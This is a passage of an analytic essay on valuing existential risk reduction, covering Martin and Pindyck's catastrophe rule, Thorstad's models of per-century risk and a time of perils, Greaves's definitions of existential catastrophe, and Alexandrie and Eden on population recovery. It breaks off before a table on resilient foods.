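Other dangers lower the value of preventing an existential catastrophe, but they can raise the value of preventing a smaller one. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine a society facing two disasters, each certain to halve its consumption at a future date unless people pay to avert it. They measure the benefit of averting a disaster by the largest share of consumption, now and at that date, that people would give up to avert it. People would give up 33% to avert one disaster if it were the only one, but 40% if the second were coming as well.

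The figure rises because people who have already lost a lot suffer more from losing the same proportion again. In this example, the satisfaction people get from consumption C is −1/C. If there is only one disaster, averting it keeps C at 1 instead of ½, which raises satisfaction at the future date from −2 to −1. If the other disaster will halve consumption anyway, averting the first keeps C at ½ instead of ¼, which raises satisfaction from −4 to −2, twice the gain. This effect does not arise when the other disaster is extinction, because nobody would be left to suffer a second loss.

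People would give up 40% of consumption to avert either one of two disasters, but only 60%, rather than 80%, to avert both. If averting each one costs 35%, either project looks worthwhile by itself. But after giving up 40% for the first, people would give up only a third of what was left to avert the second, which is less than the 35% it costs. The society therefore does best by averting only one, even though the two disasters are identical.

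Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule for independent catastrophes. If B is the benefit of each project and K its cost, both converted from shares of consumption into proportional changes in satisfaction, society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

Ranking the projects and working down the list can fail to find that set. In one example, the first project has B = 1 and K = 0.5, while two others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. The first is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33. All three together score 1.37, but the other two alone score 1.41.

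Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to rough estimates for seven dangers, from a "mega-virus" to earthquakes. Considered alone, each is worth the cost of averting it. With moderate risk aversion, society should avert five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With higher risk aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. They call several of the inputs speculative, so the lists are illustrations rather than advice.

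The problem arises when the projects together cost enough to change how much people have left to spend. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States less than 0.2% of GDP a year, so paying for it would barely affect the case for other projects. A country that followed Jones's baseline and spent 15.8% of GDP on AI risk would have to reconsider how much it could afford to spend on pandemics.

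## Risks in later centuries

A world that survives this century will still face risks in the next. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay critical of Thorstad's work, calculates that if this risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years, and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

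With numbers like these, preventing a catastrophe this century saves only a short future, because another catastrophe soon follows. A project's value therefore depends on both how much risk it removes now and how dangerous later centuries will be.

### The Simple Model

Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, presented a model in which reducing existential risk has large but not overwhelming value. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and calls it the Simple Model. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century has the same risk of extinction r, and extinction leaves nothing of value. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

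V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, made up of v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for later ones. The project is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. When the starting risk is lower, the same proportional cut adds less to the chance of survival, but the future after survival is longer on average.

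If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points D, it is worth D × v/r, so a higher starting risk makes it less valuable.

| Risk in every century | Value of the future | Halving this century's risk | Removing one percentage point this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| 1% | 99v | 0.5v | v |

The survival factor gives the same answers. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% has a survival factor of 1.0125, which adds 1.25% to a future worth 4v, a gain of 0.05v. Cutting it from 2% to 1.9%, also a reduction of one twentieth, has a factor of only about 1.001, but the future is then worth 49v, so the gain is again 0.05v. In general, the factor minus 1 is fr/(1 − r), and multiplying this by the future's value, v(1 − r)/r, gives a gain of fv. Thorstad's result is therefore the usual survival-factor calculation, applied to a future whose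 value later risks have greatly reduced.

In the Simple Model, eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than v, the value of one extra century. Thorstad points out that removing a trillionth of the risk would then be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. A higher level of risk makes no difference to the value of a relative reduction in this model, and it lowers the value of an absolute one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this is a problem for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because they usually think the high risk supports their case.

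### Separating present risk from later risk

The starting risk cancels out only because r stands for both this century's risk and the risk in every later century. Let r₁ be this century's risk and r₂ the risk in each later century. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × r₁ × v / r₂

If the risk is 20% in this century and in each later century, a 5% relative reduction in this century's risk is worth 0.05v. The same relative reduction is worth 0.5v if the risk is 20% in this century and 2% in each later century, and 0.005v if those two risks are swapped.

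Someone who learns that AI is more dangerous than they thought should value a given relative reduction in AI risk more highly, unless the discovery also raises their estimate of the risk in later centuries. Thorstad's result holds when their estimates for this century and later centuries rise by the same proportion.

In this version of the model, a project that removes D percentage points of this century's risk is worth D × v/r₂, whatever the initial risk. Risk in later centuries changes the value of each point but not the ranking of projects that only prevent extinction this century.

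### When later centuries are worth more

Later centuries might have more people, living longer and better lives. *High risk, low reward* considers what happens if the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one (linear growth), N² times as much (quadratic growth) or N³ times as much (cubic growth). A civilisation that spread through space in all directions at a constant speed might produce cubic growth. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

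- fv / r with linear growth
- fv(2 − r) / r² with quadratic growth
- fv(r² − 6r + 6) / r³ with cubic growth

The table gives the value of removing 10% of this century's risk. The column headings show the risk per century, which is again constant.

| Growth in value | 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
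| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth makes every reduction more valuable, especially when the risk is low, because humanity then has a better chance of reaching the most valuable centuries. With quadratic growth, the same relative reduction is worth about 11,000 times as much at a constant risk of 0.2% as at 20%.

Thorstad doubts that cubic growth will happen, because the expansion would have to be aggressive, last many centuries and start soon. In another paper, Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity starts settling the stars within a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk does more good than spending it on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% per century. If each new colony instead takes a thousand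 years to fill up before sending settlers to the next star, the threshold falls to about 0.145%.

The value of a century could also fall. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without extinction risk. He accepts that such long-range projections could be wrong.

Exponential growth would make the future far more valuable, but it seems unlikely to last. If income per head kept growing at 2.1% a year from today's $12,000, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

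### A time of perils

Many people who think this century is very dangerous don't expect the danger to last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations go through a "time of perils", in which they either destroy themselves or learn to control their new powers. Thorstad models this as N centuries with a high risk r, followed by a permanent drop to a low risk rₗ. The future after the drop is worth

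Vsafe = v(1 − rₗ) / rₗ

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × Vsafe

The part before the plus sign is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than v. The rest is the value gained by reaching safety, and it can be much larger. The project prevents a catastrophe this century with probability fr, and humanity then survives the other dangerous centuries with probability (1 − r)^(N−1).

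Thorstad calculates the value of removing 10% of this century's risk when the risk in each dangerous century is 20%.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The AI programme that cuts risk from 20% to 19% removes half as much risk, so it is worth half as much. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, it is worth about 8v, or 160 times its value in the Simple Model. In a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman guessed that the long-run risk might be around one in a million per century, assuming that if we live in a simulation, nobody shuts it down. At that level of later risk, the programme would be worth about 8,000v.

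Thorstad compares a long time of perils with a personal danger. If you had a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend but would probably live a long and happy life afterwards, it would make sense to spend a lot on safety. If you had a 20% chance of dying every day for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did today, so it would be better to make your remaining time as happy as possible.

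Whether a higher r makes a relative reduction more valuable depends on how long the danger lasts. The main term is r × (1 − r)^(N−1). With a higher r, the project reduces this century's risk by more, but humanity is less likely to survive the dangerous centuries that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − r = (N − 1)r, so the term is largest when r = 1/N. The table shows the share of Vsafe that humanity would gain from eliminating this century's risk, leaving out the smaller gain during the dangerous centuries.

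| Dangerous centuries | Risk of 2% in each | Risk of 20% in each | Risk of 50% in each | Most valuable when r is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.0001% | 5% |

If the danger lasts five centuries, the same relative reduction is worth more than four times as much at a risk of 20% per century as at 2%. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the reduction is worth only about a fifth as much at the higher risk.

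Removing one percentage point of risk this century is worth (1 − r)^(N−1) × 1% of Vsafe. If this is the only dangerous century, this is 1% of Vsafe at any starting risk, and the absolute measure works best in this case. If there are five dangerous centuries, removing one point is worth 0.92% of Vsafe at a risk of 2% per century and 0.41% at a risk of 20%.

### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is the best defense of the claim that reducing a high risk has astronomical value, but he doubts that the danger will pass soon enough or that the later risk will be low enough. New technology made this century dangerous, and future technology will probably be more powerful.

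Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord suggests that civilisation could develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce risk so sharply. For example, if a country with 5% of the world's population started to care equally about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. Even if the risk also fell twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, it would still be too high for most of the large values in Thorstad's table.

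In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk may rise for several centuries, but it eventually falls towards zero.

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for a time of perils, but he objects that the main dangers, from AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to divide their resources in the best possible way, while in practice each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

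Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. The distances between stars might offer better protection, but humanity won't spread that far for many millennia.

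These are good reasons not to take a time of perils for granted, but Thorstad leaves out the important possibility that advanced AI might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. He says the question is too complicated to settle in the same paper. Some dangers may also come from a change that humanity makes only once, such as building the first AI systems far more capable than people. Surviving that change could remove much of the risk, even if technology kept advancing.

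### Bostrom's one in a hundred million

Thorstad also uses the distinction between per-century and cumulative risk to criticise Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by 10^-8 would save a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom's calculation has 10^16 lives spread over a billion years, or ten million centuries, so Thorstad takes the 10^-8 to be a reduction in cumulative risk over that whole period.

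After such a reduction, humanity would need to have at least a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long. If the risk is constant, the highest risk per century that allows this is the solution to

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8

which is r ≈ 1.84 × 10^-6, or a little under two in a million. Thorstad's 2023 working paper and his blog post on the same argument both give 1.6 in a million, which would make the chance of survival about eleven times too high. The mistake doesn't affect his point. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher than either figure, so what looks like a tiny reduction in cumulative risk could require an enormous reduction in the risk per century.

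The same 10^-8 reduction saves far fewer lives if it applies only to this century's risk. Bostrom's population of one billion amounts to a billion hundred-year lives per century. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the expected number of lives after surviving this century would be five billion, so the reduction would save about 50 lives rather than a hundred million. At a constant risk of 0.1%, it would save 10,000.

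If the risk stayed at 20% per century, nobody could reduce the billion-year risk by Bostrom's figure of 10^-8 by acting only on this century. The chance of surviving for a billion years would be about 1 in 10^969,000, and eliminating this century's risk would multiply it by only 1.25. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the risk stays at 20% for ten million centuries.

### Replies that reject constant risk

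Dan Keys, a commenter on Thorstad's post, found it more natural to divide the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the next billion years. The chance of surviving both stages is one in a million. To raise it by 10^-8 without changing the risk in the distant future, people would have to raise the chance of surviving the next thousand years from 1% to 1.01%, which is a gain of one basis point, or a survival factor of 1.01.

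Thorstad replied that a constant risk could serve as a rough average if risk didn't vary much between centuries. He warned that an average would overvalue the future if most of the danger came early, because humanity would then be more likely to die out before it had achieved much.

Spreading the same total risk over more centuries can raise the value of the future as a whole while lowering the value of acting now. Suppose humanity can last for at most a hundred centuries, each worth v, and has a 50% chance of lasting that long. The future is worth 50v if all the risk comes this century, and about 72v if the risk is spread evenly. But halving this century's risk is worth 25v in the first case and only 0.25v in the second.

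Joe Benton, another commenter, would give at least a 5% chance to a short period of high risk followed by a much longer, safer one. He imagined ten centuries with a 10% risk of extinction in each, then a risk of one in a million per century. With Bostrom's population, the expected number of future lives would be about 3.5 × 10^14.

Benton then considered a project that removes one part in a hundred million of this century's risk. He estimated that it would save 1.4 million lives, but the time-of-perils formula gives a lower figure:

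10^-8 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 × 10^15 ≈ 390,000 lives

Multiplying by Benton's 5% gives about 19,000 lives, rather than the 70,000 he calculated. His project reduces risk by 10^-8 in relative terms, but by 10^-9 in absolute terms. Removing Bostrom's full 10^-8 from this century's risk would save about 190,000 lives after the same adjustment. This is about 1/500 of Bostrom's hundred million, but nearly 4,000 times the 50 lives saved if the risk stays at 20% forever.

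Thorstad responds to this kind of model by arguing that giving a scenario a probability is not an argument for it. People who expect risk to fall need to explain why it would fall while technology keeps advancing. But to dismiss Benton's estimate, a critic would have to show that the chance of lasting safety is extremely small, not just below 50%.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar case in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce existential risk to nearly zero and, if it could, a 10% chance that a world saved from one catastrophe would survive long enough to do so. Preventing a catastrophe would then be worth 1% as much as it would if long-term safety were guaranteed.

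Even on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, in which $100 spent on AI safety saves 100 lives, AI safety would still save more lives per dollar than bednets after a reduction of that size. With their other assumptions unchanged, bednets would save more only if the chance that a rescued world reached such a future were below about 1 in 4,000.

A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that the argument for reducing existential risk now relies on more than dangerous technology and a large future population. It also requires that some technology could nearly eliminate every other risk, and people who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept that.

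### How long a reduction lasts

A project can also reduce the risk in later centuries directly. In the Simple Model, eliminating all risk for N centuries is worth Nv. Removing a fraction f of the risk in every century forever is worth

[f / (1 − f)] × v / r

At a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% reduction is worth about 0.56v, compared with 0.1v if it lasts for one century. Even a permanent 90% reduction is worth only 45v.

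A project may be worth funding only if the reduction in risk lasts. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1%. Using their highest estimate of the risk, 0.02 catastrophes per century, they found that the spending would save a year of life for about 13 cents. Thorstad recalculated the cost, assuming a total existential risk of 20% in every century. It rises to $50 if the 1% reduction is permanent and to $250 if it lasts only for this century. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the spending does better than those charities only if its effects last.

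Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, treats this duration, or "persistence", as a separate part of the model. It divides time into years, which can each have their own risk and value. The expected value of the future is each year's value multiplied by the chance of surviving to the end of that year, summed over all years.

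In one of his examples, humanity faces a 20% risk over the next hundred years and a 0.01% risk each year after that, and can last for at most 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years adds as much value as 28.6 years at today's level. This lowers the century's risk only from 20% to about 19.55%, a relative reduction of 2.2%, so describing the project as a "50%" reduction would greatly overstate its effect on the century.

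Muñoz Morán then calculates the value of a 0.01% relative reduction that lasts for different lengths of time. The table gives his results in years of value at today's level.

| Years the reduction lasts | Constant risk and value | Time of perils, constant value | Time of perils, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 10,900 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| 50 | 0.0047 | 0.088 | 546,000 |
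| 500 | 0.030 | 0.21 | 1.29 million |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.31 | 2.02 million |

These benefits may still be large. Muñoz Morán counts a year at today's level as 8 billion people living at 85% of full quality of life, so 0.0018 of a year equals about 12 million years of healthy life.

The benefit grows almost in proportion to how long the reduction lasts, up to 50 years, and more slowly after that. In the time of perils, growth slows because much less risk is left to remove once the dangerous period ends. The assumption about how value grows matters far more than how long the reduction lasts. In the time of perils, a reduction that lasts one year is worth about six million times as much with cubic growth as with constant value. The report's text gives two billion years as the upper end of the range, but the highest figure in its table is about two million.

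How long the effects last can change which of two projects does more good. A project that removes 1% of the risk for 50 years does about five times as much good as one that removes 10% for a single year, if the yearly risk stays roughly the same. Muñoz Morán suspects that few projects will have effects that last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change. Someone else might also have done the same thing later. If a safeguard would work for ten years but another group would have introduced it four years from now, the project may deserve credit for only the first four years.

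In this model, the risk after the time of perils is still 0.01% a year. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' shorter version of the report calculates that humanity would then have only a 1 in 10^43 chance of surviving another million years, which practically rules out a long-lived civilisation from the start. The commenter suggests treating the level of risk as unknown. If every constant risk per century from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance of extinction in the first century is 1/2. For a civilisation that survives, the chance falls to 1/3 in the second century and 1/(n + 1) in the nth, because survival is evidence that the risk was low all along.

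The expected value of the future over Bostrom's ten million centuries would then be about 15.7v, compared with v if the risk were known to be 50%. Halving this century's risk would still be worth only about 0.5v on average, because it is worth 0.5v at almost any constant level of risk. It would raise the chance of surviving the century by half, from 50% to 75%, but valuing it at half of 15.7v, or nearly 8v, would be wrong because the worlds saved are mostly high-risk ones that will probably be destroyed soon afterwards. Uncertainty about a constant risk therefore doesn't make a relative reduction more valuable, though a real chance that the risk will fall does.

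## Catastrophes that fall short of extinction

In the models of later centuries, extinction is the only catastrophe, and it destroys all the value the future would otherwise have had. Other catastrophes would destroy only part of that value. A permanent dictatorship might leave 30% of it, and a collapse of civilisation might leave 98% if humanity recovered.

Suppose three projects cost the same. One lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, another lowers the chance of the dictatorship by 1.2 points, and the third lowers the chance of the collapse by 10 points. An evaluator can score them by value by multiplying the points each project removes by the share of future value the outcome would destroy. Scoring them by points of existential risk requires first deciding how large a loss must be to count as existential.

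| Project prevents | Share of value lost | Points if only losses above 90% count | Points if losses above 50% count | Points if losses above 1% count | Value secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Dictatorship | 70% | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.84% |
| Collapse and recovery | 2% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.2% |

Each project comes first under one of the three thresholds. Scored by value, preventing extinction comes first and preventing the collapse comes last. (The last column gives shares of the value of a future without catastrophe, not of the best feasible future.)

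A threshold is a crude way to weight catastrophes, because it counts every loss above it fully and ignores every loss below it. If the threshold is a loss of 90% of future value, preventing the dictatorship counts for nothing, and if it is 50%, a percentage point of dictatorship risk counts as much as a percentage point of extinction risk.

The weights in a value score may be guesses, and different guesses can change the ranking. If the dictatorship would leave less than about 17% of the future's value, preventing it would be the best of the three projects. Preventing the collapse would match preventing extinction if the collapse reduced the future's value by 10% rather than 2%. But a small error in a weight changes the score only slightly, whereas a slight shift in the threshold can take a project from no credit to full credit.

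Thresholds also give misleading results for projects that replace a terrible outcome with a less terrible one. If a project turns one percentage point of extinction risk into one point of risk of a dictatorship that would lose 70% of the future's value, it secures 0.3% of that value in expectation. The project gets credit for a full point of risk reduction if only losses above 90% count, and no credit if all losses above 50% count.

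### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Philosophers have not settled on a threshold for existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys definitions, starting with extinction. She refines that definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She specifies "premature" because nothing can outlast the universe, and doesn't limit the definition to *Homo sapiens* because our descendants might evolve into another species without any loss. But this definition leaves out a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to permanent subsistence, a permanent totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support.

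In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If an existential catastrophe is defined as extinction, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so under it the takeover is the catastrophe. But if there is a slight chance of escape, his definition gives no clear answer, because the loss would prove temporary if people escaped.

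Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves prefers a similar definition that also requires the loss to be permanent. She suggests that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. In the table, the choice between those numbers determines whether preventing extinction or preventing the dictatorship ranks first.

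Expected value can easily include a small chance of recovery. A dictatorship that leaves 30% of the future's expected value could be a fairly mild regime that lasts forever, or one that would destroy all of that value unless people overthrew it, which they have a 30% chance of doing. In the second case, an evaluator could instead count only takeovers that turn out to be permanent. Making a takeover 1.2 percentage points less likely makes a permanent one 0.84 points less likely, which matches the share of expected value secured. This match depends on total loss and full recovery being the only possible results. Greaves considers a definition based on actual losses reasonable, but with that definition nobody could be sure at the time of a takeover whether it was an existential catastrophe.

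Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, humanity can suffer two existential catastrophes in a row, because an event counts if it destroys most of the expected value that existed just before it. Suppose a regime takes over when the future is worth 100 units in expectation, and leaves a 1% chance of escape. Expected value falls to 1. If the regime later removes that chance, expected value falls to 0. Both events are existential catastrophes, but preventing the first saves 99 units and preventing the second saves only one.

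The same paper introduces the "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value, such as escaping from a regime like this. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover, after which people would have a 30% chance of recovering everything. A project that raised the chance of recovery to 40% would secure 1% of the future's value, as much as the extinction project, without making a takeover any less likely.

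Requiring a permanent loss can exclude very bad events. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, when life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, but it isn't permanent in her sense. She excludes such cases to focus on realistic dangers, while a value score would count the suffering in full.

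### Three bad outcomes from AI

The 20% AI risk in the running example could also combine several outcomes. Suppose there is a 4% chance that AI causes extinction, a 10% chance that AI systems permanently take control but leave people alive, and a 6% chance that a small group uses AI to establish stable authoritarian rule. If these outcomes destroy 100%, 95% and 60% of the future's value respectively, the expected loss is 4 + 9.5 + 3.6 = 17.1%.

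Leaving other risks aside, a programme that cuts this risk by one percentage point secures 1% of the future's value if it prevents extinction, but only 0.6% if it prevents authoritarian rule. Cutting each risk by a twentieth secures about 0.86%.

Reducing one of these dangers could make another worse. A technique that makes AI systems obey whoever controls them might lower the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of authoritarian rule by the same amount. On these weights, it would secure 0.7% of the future's value. An evaluator who counted only losses above 90% would credit it with a 2-point reduction in risk, and one who counted all losses above 50% would credit it with no reduction.

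The weights depend on what the AI systems or the rulers would do with their power. Greaves says that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI is intelligent and sentient. Even AI systems that felt nothing might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. But a regime that caused enough suffering could make the future worse than extinction. If such a regime left the future with −50% of its value, reducing the regime's probability by one percentage point would secure 1.5% of that value. Counting percentage points of risk can't show this, because it never gives an outcome more weight than extinction.

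Someone who held all the beliefs in this example could give four different answers when asked how dangerous AI is: a 4% chance of extinction, a 14% chance of losing more than 90% of value, a 20% chance of losing more than 50%, or an expected loss of 17.1% of value.

Published estimates of catastrophic risk don't all measure the same outcome. Michael Aird collected many of them in a database last updated in May 2020. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. A 2017 survey of AI experts also produced a figure of 5%, but it asked about an "extremely bad" long-run impact, with extinction as an example. Halving either risk would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, but in the second case some of that reduction could come from preventing outcomes other than extinction.

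Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at about 10%. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, though he warned that his numbers were "very made up". A 10% reduction in expected value could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

Estimates of the risk differ only partly because the questions differ. Ord put the existential risk from unaligned AI over a century at 10%, and James Fodor, in a direct response, put it at 0.05%. Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe, but a two-hundredfold difference probably also reflects real disagreement about the danger.

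### Whether the population recovers

The 2% weight for the collapse assumes that humanity recovers. Parfit made a similar assumption when he compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between these two is greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe, because only extinction prevents all later generations.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) test this assumption, which they call Recovery, against three models of population. They accept for the sake of argument that value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, no matter when people live them.

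In the first model, social norms determine how many children people have. If a catastrophe kills half the population, the survivors have families of the usual size, so the population stays at half the level it would otherwise have reached.

In the second model, named after Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a catastrophe have more resources each, so they become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level. This is the only one of the three models that clearly supports Recovery.

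The third model is the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern fertility. Parents value their own consumption and having children, and no fixed natural resource limits production. If many workers die but their machines and buildings survive, wages rise. Parents can then afford more children, but give up more income when they take time off to raise them. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden find that the population partly recovers if the catastrophe kills less than about 13% of people. After a larger catastrophe, the long-run fall in population is proportionally greater than the initial one.

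Wars also destroy capital. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages would stay the same. In standard economic models, each person would then have as many children as without the war, so the population would remain 50% lower.

Suppose the collapse in the first table kills half the population. If the population never recovers and each life counts equally, the collapse destroys 50% of the future's value rather than 2%. Lowering its probability by 10 percentage points would then secure 5% of that value, five times as much as the extinction project. A one-in-six chance of no recovery would make the two projects equally valuable.

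### Comparing the value of spending

To compare the value of spending on different risks, Alexandrie and Eden use a "long-term value ratio":

share of present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

The ratio of the share of future value lost to the share of the population killed is 1 for extinction, which destroys 100% of both. It is also 1 for a catastrophe that permanently halves the population. If a catastrophe kills half the population but the population recovers fully and quickly, the ratio is close to zero.

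The ratio measures cost-effectiveness only if governments already spend to save as many people alive today as possible. The last dollar spent on each risk would then save the same number of present lives. Since extinction kills twice as many people as a catastrophe that kills half the population, the last dollar spent on the smaller catastrophe must reduce its probability by twice as many percentage points. If the population never recovers, each of those points is worth half as much to the long-term future, so the last dollar spent on either risk is equally valuable.

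In the Barro-Becker model, the ratio is highest for a catastrophe that kills about 35% of people. Preventing such a catastrophe would be better value than preventing extinction, though Alexandrie and Eden say their calculation shows only that opportunities like this might exist.

In a summary of the 2025 version of their paper, Alexandrie and Eden say the case for giving priority to extinction requires only that the population partly recover from smaller catastrophes. If a catastrophe killed half of all people and the population later returned to 75% of the level it would otherwise have reached, the ratio would be about 0.5, so spending to prevent extinction would still be about twice as valuable as spending to prevent that catastrophe.

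The assumption about governments is harder to accept. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, an extra dollar spent on preventing extinction would achieve more than the ratio implies. The same dollar can also reduce several risks. Safer laboratories lower the chance of an outbreak that kills 35% of people and the chance of one that kills everyone, so a funder can't always choose between reducing one risk and reducing the other.

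Alexandrie and Eden propose combining bednets with investment as an example of a project, other than preventing extinction, that could have lasting effects. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000. The project also invests $40,000 for each life saved, roughly the world average capital per person, so that the extra person doesn't reduce the capital available to everyone else. Each $100 then pays for 0.0022 of an extra person. If every later generation is larger by the same proportion, and the expected number of future people is 10^24, the $100 produces about 275 billion future lives.

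The figure for Alexandrie and Eden's proposal is more than a thousand times the 200 million lives that Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate gives for $100 spent on health systems. Alexandrie and Eden don't compare it with the main estimate for AI safety, which is a trillion lives for $100, nearly four times the figure for their proposal.

Alexandrie and Eden's result also requires the Barro-Becker model to hold indefinitely, which they admit is questionable, and they say the proposal may be politically impractical. The model may also not fit a future with 10^24 people, which would probably involve space settlement or digital minds, because beings that can copy themselves need not follow a model of human parents. Their numbers might instead grow until energy or matter ran out, as in the Malthusian model. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that Malthusian futures could matter disproportionately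 because some of them contain the most value.

If the reachable resources in space limit how much value the future can hold, the delay from a temporary collapse would reduce that value very little. The expansion of the universe puts about 0.00000002% of the reachable universe permanently out of range each year. Delaying space settlement by 10,000 years would therefore lose only 0.0002% of the reachable universe, and losing 2% would take a delay of about 100 million years. A collapse could still reduce future value by more than this if, for example, it left the recovered civilisation with worse values or made a later catastrophe more likely.

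Fertility is already below replacement level in many high- and middle-income countries, and in modern economies it has fallen as incomes have risen. This is evidence against assuming that survivors would quickly fill the Earth again. This objection is strongest for people who expect humanity to remain on Earth with low fertility.

### Resilient foods and AI safety

Some evaluators have tried to weight lesser catastrophes directly. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared AI safety with research on foods that people could produce with little sunlight, such as mushrooms and seaweed. These foods could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years. The paper measured both kinds of work by the share of humanity's long-term potential each would save per dollar.

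The model had two versions, one using David Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of global catastrophe researchers, and the other using Anders Sandberg's inputs. The table gives the average values. A 10% food shortfall means a loss of about a tenth of the world's agricultural output.

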